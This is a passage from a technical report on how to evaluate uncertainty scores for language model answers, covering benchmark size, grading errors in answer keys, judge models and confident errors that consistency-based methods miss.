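Developers have begun to adopt this kind of scoring, at least in their own reports. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which is lenient for medicine and perhaps strict for casual trivia. They propose writing such rules into the prompts of established benchmarks, since separate tests of false answers have had little influence on leaderboards. They also concede that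 there is a case for leaving the rule unstated, because users rarely say how sure an answer has to be, and a model that abstains sensibly only when told the penalty for an error would still have to work out that penalty itself.

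## Benchmark studies of whether scores track errors

The standard test of whether an uncertainty score tracks errors uses a set of questions with known answers. The experimenter records the model's answer and uncertainty score for each question, grades the answers, and measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, usually with AUROC. The test is easy to run and repeat, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

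### How many errors are enough

A monitor can only be tested on a set that the model sometimes gets wrong, and as models improve, a fixed set runs out of errors. A standard approximation, published by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil in 1982, gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_W-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_R-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_R\,n_W}}$$

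For a monitor whose true AUROC is 0.75, this gives the following 95% margins:

| Questions | Model's accuracy | Wrong answers | Margin on the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 60 | ±0.08 |
| 200 | 95% | 10 | ±0.18 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 300 | ±0.04 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | ±0.08 |

How precisely a benchmark measures a monitor depends mostly on the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller. A thousand questions at 95% accuracy yield 50 errors, so they are no better than 200 questions at 70%, which yield 60. With only ten errors, a decent monitor could easily score 0.6 or 0.9. The difference between two monitors that rate the same answers is usually less noisy, because much of the sampling error affects both. It is therefore important to check how many errors the particular model makes on a question set before using it.

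### What each kind of question can test

Short factual questions come closest to the sotorasib example. The model answers in its own words, it either has the fact or doesn't, and repeated samples can differ in meaning. TriviaQA, with 95,000 question–answer pairs, is the usual choice. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran it on five models in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. Their figures imply accuracies from under a fifth for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to about three quarters for DeepSeek-V3, a large model from late 2024. Even DeepSeek-V3 would therefore have made thousands of errors if it answered the whole set. The set's weakness is that it dates from 2017, so models may well have trained on the questions together with their answers. A memorised answer is right and consistent, so contamination inflates a monitor's measured performance in a way that will not carry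 over to new questions.

SimpleQA is harder. The penalty score that Kalai and colleagues measured for GPT-5 implies about 1,900 wrong answers, which is enough to test whether scores track errors. SimpleQA Verified, a rechecked selection of 1,000 of the questions, provides fewer wrong answers but more accurate grading. Both sets test knowledge only if the model answers from memory, because with web search on they mostly test retrieval.

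Expert multiple-choice sets such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA need no judgment to mark because each answer is a letter, but lucky guesses count as knowledge. Questions with more options test monitoring better because fewer guesses are right. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, and its monitor perfectly separates the known answers from the guesses. With four options, as in GPQA, a quarter of the guesses are right and the monitor's AUROC is 0.93. The AUROC rises to 0.97 with ten options, which MMLU-Pro questions can have, and falls to 0.88 on true-or-false questions.

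Single-letter answers also give sampling methods little to measure. When Liang and colleagues tested four established methods on MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro, one of them, INSIDE, did no better than chance because the model's internal states were nearly identical across samples. GPQA's other problem is its small size. Its most-used subset, Diamond, has 198 questions, so a model with 95% accuracy would make only about ten errors, as in the worst row of the table. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, the same model accuracy would leave about 600 errors, although at that accuracy mistakes in the answer key could account for many of them.

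Mathematics and code have the most objective marks, because a program can compare the final number or run unit tests. Depending on how the model is prompted, though, there can be too few errors or too few right answers to test a monitor. GSM8K has 8,500 school mathematics problems. When Ou and colleagues made small models answer without writing out any working, the models got only a few percent right. With reasoning allowed, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 got about 83% right. Since a model that small does so well, GSM8K is probably close to useless for testing a monitor on today's strongest models. HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, has only 164 problems, and contamination is an obvious risk because it has been public since 2021.

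AbstentionBench collects questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details, where the model should decline or ask for clarification. Because these questions have no right answers, the test is whether a score separates them from answerable questions, rather than right answers from wrong ones. A system that declines everything would get full marks on a set with only unanswerable questions. Even when the set includes answerable questions, a classifier may recognise the unanswerable ones from their wording, without any information about what the model knows. These sets are useful for studying abstention, but they can't replace questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

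### Does any method win?

Ou and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison considered here, with 21 methods, seven measures and three question sets (TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval). They tested two sizes each of Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, none above 4 billion parameters, plus DeepSeek-V3 for the methods that need only a model's output text. Sixteen methods ran on direct answers, and the other five were designed for answers with written reasoning.

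They conclude that two methods, Deg and EigV, are consistently the best. Both sample several answers and rate how similar each pair is in meaning. Deg is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, and EigV is a soft count of distinct meanings, computed from the eigenvalues of the graph that links similar answers. Of the five sotorasib answers in the first section, three share one meaning and two share another. If similarity is 1 within a meaning and 0 across meanings, 12 of the 25 ordered pairs (including each answer paired with itself) differ in meaning, so Deg is 0.48, and EigV is exactly 2. Both methods are closely related to semantic entropy and, like it, cannot detect confident errors.

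Deg and EigV do have the best average rank over the four small models. The individual results are much less uniform. These are AUROCs on TriviaQA with direct answers:

| Model | Stated confidence | Sequence probability | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.577 | 0.676 | 0.650 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.731 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.604 | 0.618 | 0.523 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
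| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.518 | 0.597 | 0.487 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | – | – | 0.573 |

P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, is the best method for Qwen3 4B, the larger Qwen, but no better than chance for the larger Llama, so testing only one of these models would give a misleading view of the method. Performance also varies by task. On GSM8K with DeepSeek-V3, the best method is BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's own verdict on its answer. It scores 0.81, compared with 0.68 for Deg. On HumanEval with the same model, Deg scores 0.41, which is below chance. No method is best across tasks, and an average rank doesn't show how well a method works for a particular model, which is what someone choosing a method for that model needs to know.

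Ou and colleagues report that the methods did better on average for DeepSeek-V3 than for the small models on TriviaQA, and suggest that DeepSeek-V3 may be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROCs are evidence against this, since all seven methods they tried on it score between 0.48 and 0.58, while Deg reaches 0.84 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The averages rise because they include measures such as the area under the risk–coverage curve, which improve whenever the model is right more often. The AUROCs are probably low because a stronger model repeats itself more, errors included, which leaves sampling methods little variation to measure. This is one model on one dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that results from small models hold for large ones.

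The results change again when the model reasons before answering. On GSM8K, Deg rose from 0.52 to 0.87 for Qwen3 4B, and BSDetector rose from 0.37 to 0.93. Semantic entropy moved up six places in the overall ranking, while sequence probability fell ten. Part of the improvement is presumably because there were almost no right answers for the methods to find when the model answered directly. On HumanEval, reasoning made the measures slightly worse on average. The five methods built for reasoning ranked near the bottom.

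Some of the figures also suggest that the methods did not all rate the same answers. On GSM8K without reasoning, Qwen3 4B got roughly 4% right, according to the results for most methods. Averaged over all coverage levels, a perfect ranking of such answers would have an accuracy of about 17%:

$$p\,(1-\ln p) = 0.04 \times (1 - \ln 0.04) \approx 0.17$$

The reported values are 31% for stated confidence and 38% for P(True). These are possible only if the model was right far more often with those two methods, perhaps because the prompts that ask it to assess itself also change its answers. The comparison then partly measures accuracy, a problem that rating identical answers is meant to prevent. The HumanEval results for DeepSeek-V3 also look odd. They imply that it solved about a third of the problems, half the share that Qwen3 4B solved, possibly because of an error in extracting or running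 its code.

A smaller flaw is that the overall ranking counts the same quantity twice, because two of its seven measures, the areas under the accuracy–rejection and risk–coverage curves, always add up to one. Ou and colleagues also report an "empirical scaling law" that larger models produce lower uncertainty, but they base it on only two sizes per model family. Lower uncertainty is an improvement only if errors decline too, since a larger model that was more consistent in its mistakes would also fit the law.

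In a smaller, related study, Liang and colleagues examined how much information about correctness is available, whatever method is used to find it. They trained classifiers on graded answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and MMLU. The first classifier used only features of meaning, taken from the model's main answer and 20 further samples. The others added token probabilities, then the hidden state, then the contributions of individual components inside the model.

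Features of meaning predicted errors well on their own. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.871 with these features alone and 0.910 with all features. On MMLU, AUROCs ranged only from 0.796 to 0.807. The highest values, up to 0.965, came from PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. These values are probably due partly to the mixed-difficulty effect described in the previous section.

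None of the four ready-made methods, one for each kind of information, did better than the classifier trained on the same kind, though semantic entropy came closest. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because they learned from marked answers and the ready-made methods did not. As Liang and colleagues restricted the test to answers in which the model was more and more confident, all the classifiers got worse at finding the remaining errors, although the hidden state helped most there. A benchmark average therefore makes a monitor look better than it is at catching confident errors, because the average includes many errors that the model was visibly unsure about. Studies of confident errors need to report results for them separately.

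### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) asks the model to make a decision about its answer, whereas the comparisons so far score a number that the experimenter extracts. The battery has 524 items in six tasks borrowed from cognitive psychology, and Cacioli gave each item once to each of 20 recent models. He registered the plans for the first five tasks before collecting data, and the sixth is exploratory.

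The first five tasks cover learning invented words (98 items), judging factual claims with a confidence rating (90), social reasoning (116), attention (60) and comparing magnitudes (88). A typical magnitude item asks which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. After each answer the model has to choose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it is correct. The main measure is the withdrawal difference:

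$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a difference of 40 points. Since the decision has only two levels, the difference converts directly into an AUROC of $(1+\Delta)/2$, here 0.70. The table gives both for six of the models, ranked among 19 because Cacioli left DeepSeek R1 out of the rankings:

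| Model | Accuracy rank | Mean withdrawal difference | Monitoring rank | As an AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | +39.4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | +31.6 | 2 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | +27.9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | +14.6 | 9 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | +5.1 | 17 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 | 19 | 0.50 |

Cacioli sorts the models into three profiles. Four of Google's Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think show blanket confidence, keeping at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 alone shows blanket withdrawal. It took back 91% to 99% of its answers in each of the first five tasks, although its reported accuracy was 100% on four of them. Eight models show selective sensitivity, defined as an average difference of at least 15 points. The remaining six fit no profile on average.

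The word-learning task included six trick items. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. Any monitor that relied on the models' own decisions would have missed all of these confident errors.

Cacioli's data suggest that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its monitoring, so choosing models by accuracy alone does little to select for good monitoring. The paper describes the two rankings as "largely inverted", and some models fit that description. GLM-5 is first in accuracy and ninth in monitoring, while Haiku is thirteenth in accuracy and second in monitoring. But the correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal difference across models is +0.16, and a real inversion would make it strongly negative.

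The rankings depend on very few errors. Sonnet's average depends heavily on its withdrawal difference of +93.0 on the magnitude task, where its accuracy of 97.7% on 88 items means it gave two wrong answers. The difference is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both of them and 6 of its 86 right answers. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its difference on that task would have been 43, and its average (if the five tasks count equally) would have dropped from 39.4 to 29.4, moving it from first place to fourth. GLM-5's difference of +59.1 on social reasoning is based on about five errors. Parts of the battery, though new, are already saturated for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the magnitude task, so its withdrawal difference there is undefined.

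Cacioli acknowledges several other limits. The study ran each item only once per model, so it doesn't measure how much a model's decisions would change on a second run. Some conditions in the tasks have only eight or ten items. The split-half reliability, which compares results from three of the tasks with results from the other three, is 0.51, or 0.68 after the usual correction for length. Moving the profile cut-offs by five percentage points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the cut-offs as sitting on a "stability plateau". GLM-5 misses the 15-point cut-off by 0.4 points. The profiles are useful descriptions, but it would be a mistake to treat them as kinds of model.

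A keep-or-withdraw decision also depends on both how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it withdraws answers. If a system withdraws those of the previous section's ten answers that have a confidence below 0.7, the withdrawal difference is 58 points. With a cut-off of 0.5 it is 25 points, and with no withdrawals it is zero, even though the confidences are the same each time. Cacioli reads blanket confidence as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring, and keep-or-withdraw decisions alone cannot distinguish the two. Graded confidence ratings, which he plans to add, would help distinguish them.

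The sixth task (72 items) asks for a decision before the answer. The model can answer directly for full credit if it is right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers without regulating their behaviour. The scoring suggests a more charitable reading, because a hint can never earn more than half a point, so answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet's score of 0.91 implies that about 65 of its 71 direct answers were right. Answering directly is nearly always the best choice for a model that accurate, and the task would need harder questions to show whether it can regulate its behaviour. Haiku took hints on 13.9% of the items, which Cacioli counts in its favour, but it scored lower, at 0.80. Across all 20 models, the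 correlation between the withdrawal difference and the rate of direct answers was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.57, so the data show little about how the two abilities relate.

Monitoring also varied widely by task and model family. Sonnet's withdrawal difference ranged from +8.3 on word learning to a fragile +93.0 on magnitudes. On the factual-claims task, larger models did better in the GPT-5.4 family (from +17.1 to +27.7) and worse in the Qwen family (from +30.1 to +11.2), while Google's Gemma models stayed near +18 at every size. The largest Qwen is a coding model, so the Qwen models differ in more than size. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that monitoring improves with scale, or that a good result on one task predicts a good result on another.

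### Prediction without a source

When a benchmark study has enough errors and every method rates the same answers, a high AUROC is good evidence that the score predicts errors on questions like those in the set. It doesn't show where the score comes from, because an outside predictor that only recognises obscure names might also get a fairly high AUROC on PopQA. Neither Ou and colleagues nor Cacioli included such a predictor, so their results don't show whether any of the models used its own knowledge to produce its scores.

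## How errors in the answer key distort results

An AUROC can be no more reliable than the correctness labels used to compute it. Multiple-choice answers and code are easy to mark, but free text is harder because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and the answer key lists only one or a few. "KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib binds the G12C mutant of KRAS" should get the same mark, but an exact string comparison will pass only one of them. Researchers must either have people read the answers or accept approximate labels.

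Most studies accept approximate labels without checking them. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automatic labelling, but only 14 of those checked the labels against human ones.

### How software marks an answer

The older methods count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest run of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Its length divided by the number of words in the answer is the precision $P$, and divided by the number of words in the reference it is the recall $R$. The usual score combines the two:

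$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers then choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which an answer counts as right. With "KRAS G12C" as the reference, four possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sotorasib targets the KRAS G12C mutant protein | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| KRAS G12D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KRAS G12D or KRAS G12C | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

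The wrong mutation has a higher F1 than the correct full sentence, so no F1 threshold grades both correctly. Requiring a recall of 1 would, but it would also accept the last answer, which names both mutations. Methods such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves. They recognise more paraphrases but still need a threshold.

Faulty scoring software can add to these errors. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found problems in widely used implementations of two other overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU. ROUGE-2 returns zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and BLEU returns zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in the paper's question sets have only one or two words, so BLEU would mark almost every answer wrong.

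A judge model receives the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and replies yes or no to whether the two answers mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), for example, the judge only compares the texts and does not assess whether either is true. Comparing answers is easier than answering the question, but the verdict can still change with the judge model, the prompt or a second run.

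The method used to grade answers can greatly change which ones are labeled right. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that word overlap marked 25.9% of the answers to 790 questions as right, while a small judge model marked 54.6%. The AUROC of the monitor under test changed little, from 0.571 to 0.599. This is weak evidence that label errors are harmless, because bad labels can't lower an AUROC much when it is already close to chance.

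### Choosing the labels and choosing the winner

Ielanskyi and colleagues labelled the same answers with several overlap measures and judge models. The overlap measures disagreed substantially with each other and with the judges, and the rankings of uncertainty scores changed depending on which labels were used. On CoQA and SQuAD, two sets of questions about a supplied passage, the rankings fell into two groups, one from the judges and one from most of the overlap measures. ROUGE-2 and BLEU gave rankings closer to those of the judges, which Ielanskyi and colleagues take as a sign that judges may be more reliable. This is weak support because both measures return zero for short texts. The comparisons with human labels described below are better evidence.

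The researchers then tried to inflate each score's ranking on purpose. For each of 14 uncertainty scores, they picked the labelling method that made it look best and counted how often the score ranked in the top three. They compared this with how often it ranked in the top three when results were averaged over many judges.

| Uncertainty score | Top three, average over judges | Top three, most favourable labels |
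|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Total log-probability of the answer (G-NLL) | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| TokenSAR (tokens weighted by relevance) | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Choosing the best of several results nearly always raises a score, so the table shows how much cheating is possible, not how often it happens. Most of the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that they come from a small number of experiments. Even so, a researcher who could freely choose the labels could make answer length rank among the three best uncertainty scores more than half the time.

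### What random mistakes do

Suppose the labelling method flips each label with probability $p$, whatever the monitor's score. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the AUROC that an experimenter would then measure:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

If the true AUROC is 0.80 and 10% of labels are flipped, the measured AUROC is 0.74. The derivation in the paper's appendix assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common. A good model is right more often than it is wrong, and flipped labels then lower the measured AUROC much more.

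If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 10% of the labels are flipped, the answer key still marks 90 of the wrong answers as wrong, but it also marks 90 of the 900 right answers as wrong. Half of the 180 answers marked wrong are therefore right, and we can't expect any monitor to flag them as errors.

For the general case, let $\pi$ be the true share of wrong answers. Let $\alpha$ be the share of right answers among those marked wrong, and $\beta$ the share of wrong answers among those marked right:

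$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\pi)p}{(1-\pi)p + \pi(1-p)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p)}$$

AUROC compares an answer marked wrong with one marked right. Both labels are correct with probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$, and the monitor then orders the pair properly with its true AUROC, $A$. Both are false with probability $\alpha\beta$, and the chance of an apparent success is $1-A$. If exactly one label is false, the two answers are really of the same kind and the chance is one half. Adding the cases gives

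$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = A\,(1-\alpha-\beta) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the same result in a more general setting. When half the answers are wrong, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal $p$ and the simple formula returns. In the example of 1,000 answers, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is about 0.012, so a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.65. Other combinations, again for a true AUROC of 0.80, give these values:

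| Share of answers that are wrong | 2% of labels flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

A labelling method that was good enough for a weak model may therefore be useless for a strong one. Label errors also distort comparisons between models. With 10% of labels flipped, two equally good monitors would appear to score 0.72 on a model with 70% accuracy and 0.59 on a model with 95% accuracy, so the stronger model would seem worse at detecting its own uncertainty.

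When monitors rate the same answers, label errors preserve their order on average but shrink the differences between them, because each monitor's score keeps the same fraction of its distance from 0.5. If 10% of the answers are wrong and 10% of the labels are flipped, a true gap of 0.06 becomes 0.03, and an experimenter needs roughly four times as many answers to detect it.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) give an equivalent version of the formula in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, but they use "true positive rate" to mean the share of answers marked right that are right. The term normally means the share of right answers that the method marks right. A reader who put rates of 0.9, as normally defined, into their formula would get 0.74 whatever the model's accuracy, even where the correct figure is 0.65.

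### Mistakes that follow the score

Random labelling mistakes make a good monitor look worse, but systematic ones can make a bad monitor score higher than a good one. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group are long sentences. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a monitor that flags long answers as likely errors has an AUROC of 0.50. A second monitor, whose scores don't depend on length, has an AUROC of 0.75. If the labelling method marks all 30 long right answers as wrong, as ROUGE-L did with the full sentence about sotorasib, and makes no other mistakes, the length monitor's measured AUROC rises to 0.86 and the better monitor's falls to 0.64.

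Santilli and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real evaluations. They tested eight types of uncertainty score on four models and four question sets, changing only the labelling method. Long answers tend to have a low whole-answer probability, which makes them look uncertain. They also tend to have a low ROUGE-L F1, because extra words lower the precision. The two measures therefore agree partly because both respond to length. Length alone was competitive with proper uncertainty scores under overlap and embedding labels, but came last under judge labels.

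Each of 450 answers received four human judgments to test which labels were reliable. The judge models agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Agreement for ROUGE-L's F1 depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between question sets. The models that wrote the answers had been told to use a brief but complete sentence, so length is probably a bigger problem here than for answers of one or two words.

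However, length may not be entirely spurious. When results were averaged over judges, it still ranked in the top three in 31% of the cases that Ielanskyi and colleagues studied. They suggest that a model may ramble when it doesn't know the answer. The two studies used different models and mostly different questions, so either result could be specific to its setting.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for systematic mistakes, but it handles only part of the problem. When one label in a pair is false, the formula gives the monitor an even chance, which is correct only if the mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's score. In the length example, the mistakes are closely related to the score, which causes the reversal.

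Ilia and Aziz compared seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic labels, using four small models and about 100 answers for each combination of model and question type. The scores that performed best with human labels usually dropped the most with automatic ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, which fell by an average of 0.11 with the better automatic labeling methods and 0.22 with middling ones. The weakest score had an AUROC of 0.69 with human labels, which fell by 0.07 and 0.05 respectively.

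Random mistakes would produce some of this, since they pull a monitor's AUROC towards 0.5 in proportion to its distance from 0.5. Selection would add more, because a score that ranks first on 100 answers has probably been a little lucky and will tend to drop when the labels change. These two effects don't explain everything. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the sampled answers ranked last with an AUROC of 0.67, and poor labelling methods raised it by 0.29 on average. Random flips can only pull this AUROC towards 0.5. Small samples could explain part of the rise, but a shared bias is more likely to be the main cause.

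A judge's overall accuracy is only a rough guide to this danger. Ilia and Aziz found that judges with similar agreement with human labels could still rank the uncertainty scores quite differently, because the ranking depends on which answers a judge gets wrong. They recommend checking whether human and automatic labels produce the same ranking of monitors, as well as whether the labels match.

### Averaging over judges

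Ielanskyi and colleagues propose labeling the answers several times, with different judge models, prompts and runs. They calculate an AUROC from each set of labels and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, or about ±0.08 at 95% confidence, which is as large as many reported differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little further. Judging for all their experiments cost about $40, since a judge writes only a word or two per answer.

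The halving is weaker evidence than it seems. They estimated it by drawing repeatedly, with replacement, from a fixed pool of 14 results, and the spread of an average of four such draws is always half that of one. It would have halved even if every judge had made the same mistakes. Of the 16 judge configurations they list, 11 use Llama 3 models, so shared mistakes are a real possibility. (A judge may also share errors with the model that wrote the answers.)

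Averaging the AUROCs also doesn't correct the shrinkage caused by random mistakes. If each of five judges flips 10% of labels on a balanced set, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as about 0.74 with each judge's labels, and the average is also about 0.74. Taking a majority vote on each label before calculating the AUROC would do better. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 1% of answers, and the AUROC would be 0.79. It seems sensible to report both the majority-vote AUROC, as the best estimate, and the separate AUROCs, to show how much the choice of judge matters.

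To combine results across tasks, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrow the Elo rating from chess. Every uncertainty score starts at 1,000 points. The procedure repeatedly picks an experiment and two scores at random, and the one with the higher result wins. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the current ratings, the expected result for $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and $A$'s rating changes by $2(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After 100,000 such games the ratings have settled, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. The method can combine experiments that did not all test the same scores. It ignores the size of a win, though, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.2, and biased labels produce biased ratings. No score was best across all tasks, and simple ones were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

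### Better labels and their costs

Tasks that a program can check exactly avoid approximate labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where unit tests check the code, and COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text obeys stated constraints. On COLLIE, most judges failed to reproduce the ranking that exact labels gave, and only the largest, with an adapted prompt, came close. But the best uncertainty score changes with the task, so results on code are weak evidence about factual questions. Two of their other tests need no correctness labels. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for unanswerable questions, and the other checks whether it rises as more words of a passage are shuffled. A monitor can, however, react to bad input in these ways without detecting its own mistakes.

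For factual questions, using judges from different developers is an easy precaution, particularly when the monitor is trained on labels. A probe can learn a judge's mistakes, and if the same judge labels the test answers, repeating those mistakes raises the probe's score. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* avoids this by using a Qwen model to label the training answers and a Llama model to label the test answers.

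A human-marked sample is the best check on the judges, and studies should also report how well the annotators agree. Ilia and Aziz found a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.88 between two annotators on TriviaQA, but 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous questions. A small sample can reveal a bad judge, but it cannot precisely correct the results. Suppose people check 100 answers that a judge marked wrong and find that half are right. The 95% margin of error on that share is about ten percentage points either way, so a measured AUROC of 0.65 could correspond to a true value from 0.75 to 0.88, even if the judge's mistakes are random. For a strong model, the sample should include extra answers marked wrong, because a random sample would contain very few.

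Researchers can also remove disputed questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in the answer key for the majority of them. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the accepted answers include several names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". A third has the answer "(Wild) at", presumably a corrupted form of "wild cat".

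Removing such questions is reasonable if the rule is fixed in advance and does not use the monitor's scores. It can still overstate the monitor's performance, because judges also disagree about borderline answers, which may be the hardest for a monitor to assess. Reporting the AUROC with and without the disputed questions would show the size of the effect. Looking for disagreement also fails to catch keys that are clearly worded but false. Every judge will apply such a key in the same way, and so will human annotators who are told to compare the answer with the reference and ignore what they know, as Santilli and colleagues' annotators were.

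## Experiments that separate consistency from correctness

A consistency score works well when the answers a model repeats are usually right. On TriviaQA, Taparia and colleagues grouped questions by how much a model's answer changed when they resampled it and when they reworded the question. The model was wrong on 83% of the questions where both kinds of change were greatest and 17% of those where both were smallest. Variation was therefore a good guide to errors overall, but a consistency score does little to flag the errors among the most stable answers.

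A single AUROC hides this. Let $q$ be the share of wrong answers that the model gives consistently. Let $A_{\text{con}}$ be the AUROC when only those errors count, and $A_{\text{var}}$ the AUROC for the errors that vary from sample to sample. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = q\,A_{\text{con}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{var}}$$

A score that achieves 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on consistent ones gets a respectable 0.80 overall if a fifth of the errors are consistent, and 0.67 if half are.

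### A test set of confident errors

Those two values are averages from an experiment by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's greedy answer, which is the one it gives with randomness switched off, and drew 15 more answers at a fairly low level of randomness. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples matched it in meaning, they counted it as what this report calls a confident error. They then tested each method on two sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one with only confident errors and one with only varying errors. These are the mean AUROCs over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ:

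| Method | Varying errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy is close to true by definition. The experimenters picked these errors because the samples agreed, so an entropy computed from the same samples would be at its minimum, and a wrong answer could at best tie with a right one. (A few of the individual values are slightly above 0.5, so the entropy probably came from other samples or also used token probabilities.)

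P(True) was less accurate on confident errors but stayed above chance, which a score that measured only output consistency could not do. Whether P(True) or semantic entropy works better therefore depends on the mix of errors. Based on the averages in the table, semantic entropy has the higher overall AUROC when confident errors make up less than about 32% of all errors, and P(True) does above that share.

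That share probably grows as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many confident ones, or slightly more. A consistency score would then have a lower AUROC on a larger model even if it detected each kind of error as well as it did on a smaller one. Sampling methods had low AUROCs on DeepSeek-V3 in the comparison by Ou and colleagues, which fits this pattern.

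The probes did best, even on a question set they had not seen. However, for this test the researchers trained them on sets in which every wrong answer was a confident error, so the probes could not succeed by learning that consistent answers are right. Ordinary training data also contains many varying errors, and a probe trained on it can do fairly well by learning that shortcut.

### Is uncertainty estimation only clustering?

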